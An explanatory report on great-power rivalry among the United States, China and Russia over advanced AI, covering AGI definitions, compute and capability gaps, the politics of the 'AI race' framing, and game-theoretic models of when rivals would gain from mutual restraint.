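# Great-power rivalry between the United States, Russia and China and the prospects for arms control on artificial general intelligence

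## The three powers, advanced AI and the meaning of arms control

The United States regards China and Russia as its chief strategic rivals, and both governments see the United States the same way. All three countries have nuclear weapons. American and Chinese companies also build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and some people in both countries think better AI could settle the rivalry in favour of whoever has it. The question for arms control is whether states that may have to fight one another can agree to limit a technology that each believes may decide the contest.

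Diplomats as well as scholars have begun to face the question. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. What such talks could achieve depends partly on what each side thinks it is discussing, and the key terms are poorly defined.

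### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks. CNAS uses nearly the same words, but no definition has official standing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contributors chose their own definitions. Most of these shared four elements: the system does tasks that people value, does them at least as well as a human, does so across many fields, and works with some autonomy. Negotiators could dispute any of these elements. "As well as a human" might mean as well as an average office worker or the best specialist alive, so two governments could sign a ban on AGI and then disagree in good faith about whether a particular system counted as AGI.

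Superintelligence, which lies further in the future, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI once better ones appear.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Researchers measure a model's training compute by counting the arithmetic operations used to train it. Several proposals for an international agreement would cap training compute rather than capability, because chips are physical objects and operations can be counted, neither of which is true of "human level" ability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concedes that such a cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models beneath it. These improvements have a large effect. Epoch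 AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 Thinking with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

The United States has recently made the terminology more confusing. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that SI under the order means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The existing statute covers any machine-based system, even a spam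 filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set.

Beijing still says "AI", and the technology industry still uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine beyond human ability. An American delegation that offered to discuss limits on "super intelligence" could therefore mean, in its own official vocabulary, limits on every recommendation algorithm in the country, while its counterparts understood the offer to cover machines that do not yet exist. American usage is also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy Departments.

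### What counts as arms control

The classic definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers all "military cooperation between potential enemies" that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it.

This definition requires less than people tend to think. It assumes that the parties are hostile to each other, and it does not require them to reduce their weapons. Schelling and Halperin left open whether a good arrangement would involve fewer weapons, different weapons, or even more weapons of some kinds. An informal understanding can count as well as a treaty.

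Disarmament, the removal of weapons, is a narrower and more ambitious aim than arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an attempt to remove one whole class of weapons. Arms control can leave enormous forces in place. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against missiles but kept the missiles themselves, reasoning that a country open to retaliation would not strike first. Non-proliferation concerns who may have a weapon at all. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs.

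Export controls don't require the target's consent. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in force since October 2022, are the most important example for AI.

Confidence-building measures include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which gave each leader a quick way to find out what the other was doing but limited no weapons. A hotline counts as arms control under the 1961 definition, but later usage mostly distinguishes confidence-building measures from arms control. The distinction is useful for AI because governments can agree to talk in an emergency without giving up anything they want to build.

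### Why AGI fits the model badly

Nuclear arms control dealt with objects that governments owned, that had one use, and that the other side could count by satellite or inspection. AI differs on all three points, though not always by as much as people suggest.

AI is difficult to bring under arms control partly because it is general-purpose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, so inspectors can monitor it without inspecting the rest of the economy. Military and civilian AI, however, are deeply entangled and often do the same things. Software that schedules a retailer's deliveries may also schedule an army's supplies. To check the military use, an inspector has to examine the civilian one too, which exposes commercial secrets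 as well as military ones.

The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control, in which states use treaties to regulate, monitor and verify a technology, is poorly suited to AGI. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control is a good deal broader, so this conclusion does not cover everything they include in the term.

Cold War governments bargained over their own missiles, but AI is built by private companies. An American or Chinese president who agreed to a limit would be promising restraint by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which all have customers and competitors to consider. Stanciuc noticed that the copy of the renaming order Trump posted online bore his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. If technology leaders are involved in a change of name, they would surely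 have to be involved in setting a ceiling on training runs.

Models are also easy to copy, which makes them hard to control. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who holds the file can duplicate it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it planned to publish the weights within days. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves. No signatory could recall the file once it was published. But a copy is of little use without chips to run it, and Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The ease of copying models does not make chips much harder to control.

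The last difficulty is probably the most awkward politically. AI is useful long before it is a weapon, so a country that holds it back immediately gives up economic growth and research, whereas a country that gives up a warhead loses no economic output. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. If a rival's AGI would not decide everything, a state has less reason to race for it and less to fear from a partial agreement, but also less reason to accept a real economic loss to prevent a danger that may never arrive. Finke accordingly draws on weapons treaties as precedents for the scale of the risk and on environmental treaties as precedents for the income that the parties forgo.

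### Where the three countries stand

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with a score of 144.6, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in mid-April.

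By late 2026 the gap looked smaller. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model whose weights are also public, 177 days behind. Raschka was comparing models with public weights to models with private ones, but this comes close to comparing China with the United States, because American firms had the best private models and Moonshot, a Chinese firm, had the best public one. A separate Epoch AI calculation of the same kind gave an average lag of four months since January 2026.

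The American lead is much wider in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of some 500 AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, located about 75% of the computing power in its data in the United States and 15% in China. These figures give only a rough proportion, because the survey captured only a fraction of the world's total and both countries have built a great deal since. Individual training runs show a similar imbalance. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, over a hundred times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking that year, though the two models scored 147 and 145.

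China's engineers still regard compute as a problem. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an otherwise upbeat article in a state newspaper, quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, on the problems caused by the country's fragmented hardware. Chinese AI chips often run on different software, so developers lose time adapting their models from one to another. The United States leads on some other measures and China on others. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the United States had 50 leading models to China's 30 and $285.9 billion of private investment, while China had 41% of the top research papers.

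The United States and China may also have different goals. CNAS judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Russia is far behind the United States and China in AI. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex train large language models, but no Russian model has been at the frontier, as Epoch AI defines it, since 2023, and Western sanctions have restricted Russia's access to advanced chips since 2022. Tortoise Media, a British news organisation, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its 2024 index of national AI capacity. Russia's claim to a place in arms control negotiations rests on its nuclear arsenal, and writers on the subject often leave it out. CNAS treats the contest as one between Washington and Beijing, and Finke assumes an agreement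 between the NATO states and China, with weaker AI powers outside it.

### Why estimates of the gap disagree

Reputable estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from tiny to wide. Stanford put it at 2.7% in March 2026. China Daily reported Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 15% early in the year, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that China was falling behind on a US government benchmark, though DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests. Estimates that favor either country tend to come from people with a stake in it, but that explains only part of the variation.

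A 3% difference in test scores may represent a few weeks of work or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Impressions of Chinese AI also depend on when models are compared. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the testing platform Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models. In late October its successor scored 55 on the same platform, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

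Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so a single fixed set of tests misjudges how the gap has changed over the years. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2's score a range of 141 to 147. The bottom of that range matches an OpenAI model from January 2025 and the top roughly matches Grok 4, from July of that year, so the seven-and-a-half-month lag could be anywhere from under five months to ten.

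A more basic problem for arms control is that a lag counted in months doesn't show how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take up this question in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If the derived part is large, Chinese progress would slow along with American progress, and Washington would lose less of its lead through restraint than a seven-month or three-month figure implies. If the homegrown part dominates, Chinese developers would catch up. The published lags cannot settle which is true, because they all describe a period when both countries were going as fast as they could.

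## Near-peer competition and the claim of an AI race

A negotiator can learn little from a three- or seven-month lag in AI until someone decides what kind of rival the lagging country is. American officials have used several labels for China in the past decade. Most come from military planning and apply only loosely to AI.

### Great powers, peers and near-peers

A great power is a state with enough military and economic strength that countries well outside its region must consider what it wants. No institution formally grants this status. Russia is considered a great power largely because of its nuclear arsenal and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, while China would probably qualify by the size of its economy alone.

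A peer is a great power that can match the strongest one. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, were using the word before any country clearly qualified as one. *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman et al., 2001) models the relation between a "hegemon", the dominant power, and a "proto-peer", a state that might one day equal it. The proto-peer chooses among ways of gathering power, and the hegemon among ways of holding it back. A strategy that is too confrontational may make an enemy of a state that would have stayed neutral, while one that is too conciliatory may help a competitor grow faster. The hegemon's misperceptions of the other state can also change the outcome.

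When Pentagon leaders called China a "near-peer", they implied that it might have similar capabilities but never enough to be an equal, according to RealClearWorld's *China Is No Longer a "Near-Peer" Competitor With U.S.* (2023). The term has no numerical threshold, and a country can be a near-peer in some areas but not others. In AI, China looks like a near-peer on test scores but much less like one in compute.

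Near-peers have difficulty agreeing to a freeze because the leader worries that the follower will use it to catch up, and the follower worries that it will make second place permanent.

### Official language from 2017 to 2026

"Great power competition" became the organising idea of American strategy in December 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Great Power Competition* (2024) dates the underlying change earlier, with first signs in 2006–2008 and a clear shift by 2014, but no administration before Trump's first had built its security and defence strategies around it. The day after the security strategy was published, McInnis (2017) noted in *The 2017 National Security Strategy* that the administration had again made great-power rivalry a central concern, alongside rogue states and terrorism.

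In 2017, the White House wrote that China and Russia both wanted to "shape a world antithetical to U.S. values and interests". Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne (2018) objected in *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer; China Is a Peer, Not a Rogue* that the two countries posed different problems and called for different responses. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Missing, Irregular Half of Great Power Competition* (2020), the Pentagon had reorganised itself around competition without defining it, so officers could not agree on whether to prepare for a major war or for low-level coercion short of war.

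In 2022, the Biden administration called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its plans, and described it as the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order. It called Russia an "acute threat" that lacked China's range of capabilities.

The term "near-peer" entered the US national security strategy in late 2025. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) describes a relationship between a rich economy and a very poor one that has turned "into one between near-peers". The Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a "near-peer"* treats this as a reclassification of China and the most revealing admission in the strategy. That may be reading too much into the sentence, which is about trade and has no bearing on missiles or AI models. The larger change was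 in emphasis. Scott Anderson wrote for Brookings that major power competition had disappeared from the list of American priorities.

The Pentagon went further in its January 2026 defence strategy. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* found that the strategy dropped the description of China as a strategic competitor used in the 2018 and 2022 versions, and publicly assured China that the United States did not aim to dominate, strangle or humiliate it. The strategy also proposed more contact between the two militaries to support "strategic stability", whereas the first Trump administration had tried to reduce such contact. It still ranked China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century, according to a line quoted by ThePrint.

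Chinese analysts noticed the softer wording but were mostly unwilling to rely on it. CSIS cites a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies who saw room for a better atmosphere but no sign that Washington had given up containing China in Asia. Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy* reports the same caution across China's strategic community.

The language about AI stayed combative even as the military language softened. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Four months later, the White House rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" in its security strategy. The two statements are compatible if dominance in AI means only leading one industry.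 But a Chinese official who believes that AI will decide the balance of power has no reason to read them so generously, and the security strategy itself lists AI among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power".

Beijing's language also varies with the audience. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese action plan on global AI governance in Shanghai that appealed for "global solidarity". Three months earlier, Xi had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI (translation from Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had combined both tones, calling for cooperation on safety while objecting to exclusive groups and technological barriers, an implicit complaint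 about American chip controls.

The term "strategic stability" could also cause misunderstanding. American nuclear specialists mostly use it for a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first or to build up its forces quickly. Xi and Vladimir Putin rejected that definition as too narrow in a joint statement in June 2016. They wanted the term to include political conditions such as non-interference and restraint in expanding military alliances. If the United States offered to discuss AI and strategic stability, the Pentagon might therefore expect to talk about hotlines and nuclear command, while Chinese diplomats might expect to raise alliances and export restrictions.

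### What the word "race" asserts

People who speak of an AI race between the United States and China usually mean that both states are trying to build AGI, that the first to succeed will gain a lasting advantage over the other, and that a country that holds back will let its rival win.

These claims are independent. Two states could both want AGI and find that the winner's lead lasted six months. Or only one state might be pursuing AGI, in which case it could slow down without losing to anybody. Whether arriving first would be decisive depends on technology and military power, and cannot be settled by reading policy documents. It is easier to test whether both states want AGI, because governments and companies leave records.

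The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that Washington has adopted an arms-race model for a contest that looks more like an innovation race or a platform race. A simple race has a finish line and one winner, and an arms race relies on secrecy and denial. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, while a platform race depends on how widely people adopt a country's technology.

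Parts of the Trump administration appear to agree, at least about what winning the race would mean. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, told an interviewer that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. The claim that both states seek AGI is therefore weaker for the United States than it sounds. Some of the people who wrote the 2025 plan had a different goal in mind, although American companies openly seek AGI and senior Biden officials feared that China would get there first.

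### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes a strong case that China is racing. He traces the aim to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed mathematical models and theory of "general artificial intelligence" among its research goals. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

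Local governments then took up the term. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared computing power and public datasets. Anhui province co-hosted a national AGI competition with more than 300 teams, and some winners who set up locally could claim subsidies worth millions of dollars. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into five subfields, such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. A few months later Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

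This evidence is substantial, but some of it depends on translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or "general-purpose AI". Johnson quotes the term from the 2017 plan as an early sign of the AGI goal, but writes a few pages later that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it by name. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017.

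He and his critics also disagree about the AI+ plan, the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy by 2035. Johnson concludes that it "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of national modernisation. Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Both can be right, because Johnson infers the goal from passages about software agents and large models. But a government that wanted to rally the country behind AGI would presumably have used the word, as its own cities had.

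China's central government used the term AGI in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian considers this a real change because the drafters listed AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", so the milder translation no longer works. The plan also makes part of a 2025 essay in The Wire China out of date. In that essay, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. Still, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "Explore" is a weak verb, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

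Most specialists who study Beijing's spending think it is not racing to build AGI. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and American Affairs describes this view of AI as a general-purpose technology as perhaps the most influential in Chinese policy and practice. Transformer found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need.

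The gap in private spending is just as wide. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu is too small to represent Chinese spending as a whole. Alibaba alone promised in early 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years, though that is still a fraction of the American total. Low spending is ambiguous evidence about intentions, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips would spend less on AGI even if it wanted AGI badly.

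CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that China's approach is a messy, unfinished mixture of all four. This fits the evidence better than Johnson's account of a single state-directed project. It allows for a city government that funds AGI research, a planning ministry that wants productivity, and a chief executive who talks about superintelligence shortly before seeking investment.

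The two countries may also be aiming for different things. In many American laboratories, the leading theory is that AI will learn to do AI research, so each generation of models builds the next and progress compounds. Many Chinese researchers expect general intelligence to need a body. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), describes a loop in which a model learns to see and reason as well as talk, predicts how the physical world will respond to an action, carries out the action through a robot and learns from the result. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a critical pathway to AGI in Chinese thinking. The approach suits a country with many factories and too few chips, as Qian observes, but it would take longer than the American one.

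This is only partly reassuring, because Qian also describes Chinese laboratories doing what Silicon Valley would recognise as self-improvement without using the name. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Companies that do not believe in AGI still have a reason to automate software engineering, since it can lower their costs. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

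Many companies and institutes in the United States and China seek AGI, but the claim that both states seek it is only weakly true of the Chinese state. A government that has not committed its future to AGI should find it easier to accept a limit, but may also see less reason to negotiate one. An agreement that relied on declared intentions would miss laboratories such as MiniMax. Chinese negotiators might see a ceiling on the largest training runs as a fair exchange if they believed the American route led to AGI, or as an American concession that required little of China if they believed the embodied route did.

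### How the framing could change the odds of agreement

Critics of the race framing think it is inaccurate and leads people to act in ways that make agreement harder. The evidence is better for some of these effects than for others.

Whether a joint slowdown benefits a country depends partly on how much first place is worth. For example, a slowdown might spare the country 5 points of harm from accidents but add a one-in-ten chance that its rival cheats and takes first place. If first place is worth 20 points, the expected loss from cheating is 2 points and the slowdown is worthwhile. If first place is worth 100 points, the expected loss is 10 and the slowdown is not worthwhile, even though the rival's behaviour is the same. A politician who describes AI as a race for permanent supremacy is in effect claiming that first place is worth the larger amount.

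Recent American chip policy seems to have depended more on what officials thought the prize was than on whether they spoke of a race. Biden officials who worried about losing a race to AGI imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to "maintain as large a lead as possible". Trump officials also speak of a race, but several of them define victory as worldwide sales of American technology, and the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China chips that the Biden administration would have withheld. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's hard lobbying and Trump's desire for a trade deal may also explain the change.

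Talk of a race may also encourage each government to assume the worst about the other. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman writes that around 2020, serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing suspected the other country of putting AI in or very near its nuclear command system, even though AI was then too unreliable for anyone to want it there. Unofficial talks helped to dispel the fear, and in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The suspicions therefore did not prevent an agreement, and may have prompted one. Edelman's account does not show that talk of a race caused them, since two nuclear powers that distrust each other could easily suspect the worst without it.

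The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written by a critic of American chip policy, warns that Beijing might act pre-emptively against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it came to believe that the AI race had a decisive finishing line and that American companies were nearing it with chips made on the island. The article also raises the possibility of attacks on data centres. Nobody can test these warnings in advance, because they concern a crisis that has not happened, but they have some support in the RAND work of 2001, which gave considerable weight to a dominant power's misperceptions.

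There is much more evidence of the race story being used against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the federal AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. According to *The New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official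 later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

These records show that companies used the argument, but they are weaker evidence of whether it worked. California's legislators passed SB 1047 despite the campaign, and when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than the risks of their use. Anthropic also cites competition with China to support stricter chip controls, while Nvidia cites it to oppose them, so the race framing may be more a common lobbying argument than a cause of policy.

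Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's approach to China. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the research behind Transformer's article and the Wire China essay, so the two pieces should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

The claim of a race also affects contact between the two countries. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a lobbying group funded by Meta suggested that he was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The international network of AI safety institutes had already left out Chinese institutions, and the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research body, on a trade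 blacklist. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks and others that the first line of the AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

That last remark is the most direct evidence that American language affects Chinese politics, and it is one person's comment at one meeting. The exclusions are better documented, but a government worried about espionage or censorship might have made the same decisions even without the idea of a race. Trump also seems better protected from the political cost than a senator or a university laboratory. He discussed AI with Xi in May 2026. By then, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was expected to lead talks with Beijing, although Bessent had publicly objected to letting any other country set the global standard for AI safety. Ryan Hass of Brookings had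 predicted something similar because Trump did not seem to fear looking weak on China.

### How much of the race is fiction

Academics were criticising the race framing before ChatGPT was released. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it would encourage cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also worried about a real race, and suggested that researchers describe AI in ways that encouraged collaboration. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was using sharper language, calling the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might become self-fulfilling.

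In the Wire China essay, he and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is among American companies and that China is the excuse for it. They see China's work on AI safety and its stated interest in cooperation as an opportunity the United States is wasting. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, once shared part of this worry. According to the Cairo Review, he feared in 2017 that an American–Chinese race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He has since become a prominent advocate of staying ahead of China.

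One objection is that the contest is real and that denying it would be naive. China's leaders want technological leadership, and Johnson quotes them saying so. Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones. Patricia Kim, another Brookings scholar, calls the AI rivalry real and consequential, though she also argues for joint action against terrorists and rogue states. The RAND study gives the objection some support too, because in its account excessive conciliation was as much an error as excessive hostility.

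The two camps are closer on the details than their titles suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the countries is inevitable for now. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), of the conservative Hudson Institute, regards Chinese AI as a vehicle for authoritarian values. Yet he thinks neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for lasting dominance, because the contest is too close and America's own nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Participants in a panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) insisted that American AI strategy could not ignore China, but also cautioned against calling the competition a simple or symmetric race. The remaining disagreement is over whether the race is winner-takes-all, a view with fewer defenders among China specialists than among executives and politicians.

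The charge that the race framing is self-fulfilling is harder to assess. Hass argues that the chip controls, which American officials justified by the race, led China to expand and speed up its campaign for self-reliance, though he concedes that the campaign began before the controls. AGI entered the Five-Year Plan after several years of loud American talk about a race, as the theory would predict. But Qian attributes the new wording mainly to Chinese scientists who had been promoting their own ideas about AGI from below, and to the chip shortage, which pushed them towards theories that needed fewer chips. If she is right, American rhetoric contributed little directly, although American export policy helped to create the shortage.

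Weak historical evidence suggests that harsh language tends to follow hostility. A study of past great-power rivalries from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2020) treated abuse of a rival's whole population as a strong but lagging indicator that a relationship had gone bad. Britain and the United States, and later the United States and the Soviet Union, mostly confined official criticism to the other side's leaders, and they avoided war. "Race" is a much milder word than such abuse, and the correlation rests on a handful of cases. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that better vocabulary alone would make Washington and Beijing easier to reconcile.

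CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises a report in which Daniel Remler urges American policymakers to measure the absolute risks of Chinese models instead of asking how far ahead the United States is. Remler considers those models a growing threat to national security, but his approach might also make modest agreements easier to negotiate. Two governments could examine whether a particular model helps people make biological weapons without first agreeing on who is ahead, whereas neither can accept a limit designed to preserve the other's lead.

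## When rivals would gain from mutual restraint

Two states can end up racing each other even if both only want to be safe. *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), examines why. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to become more secure make others less secure. Since no higher authority protects them, the others respond with steps of their own. The United States might, for example, train a model to find flaws in the software of its power grid before an enemy does. The same model could find flaws in China's grid, and Chinese planners could not tell from outside which use Washington intended. If they trained a similar model for their own protection, American planners would face the same uncertainty.

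Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI does poorly on the second condition because its military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart. Nobody knows whether it will favour attack or defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI will favour attackers by designing biological weapons or locating submarines, but also arguments that countermeasures would defeat such uses.

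### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether two rivals can escape a race depends on what each expects to gain from racing. Suppose advanced AI is worth 10 points in total to states A and B. If both hold back until they know how to control it, they get 5 points each. If only one races, it gets W points and its rival gets the rest, but racing has a probability r of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is the same and each has an even chance of coming first.

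If W is 10 and r is 20%, the expected payoffs (A's first, then B's) form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing: it gets 8 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4, though both would have preferred the 5 they would get if both held back.

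Now raise the risk of catastrophe to 60% and change nothing else:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state still does best by racing if its rival races, but if its rival holds back, it now does better by holding back too, scoring 5 instead of 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them could catch a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, being certain that the rival will hold back doesn't help, because racing is still the better choice.

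Whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on their beliefs about both loss of control and decisive advantage. If the winner gets W of the 10 points and the risk of losing control is r, a lone racer expects W × (1 − r) points, compared with 5 for mutual restraint. Racing alone is therefore better unless r exceeds 1 − 5/W, which is 50% if W is 10 and about 29% if W is 7. Two governments that both put the risk at 40% would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they thought the winner would take all 10 points, because a lone racer would expect 6. They would be in a stag hunt if they thought the loser would keep 3 points, because a lone racer would expect only 4.2.

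The two governments may disagree about W. If Washington believes it is 10 and Beijing believes it is 7, then at a risk of 40% Beijing would honour a pause but Washington would not. If Beijing understands this, it will race too.

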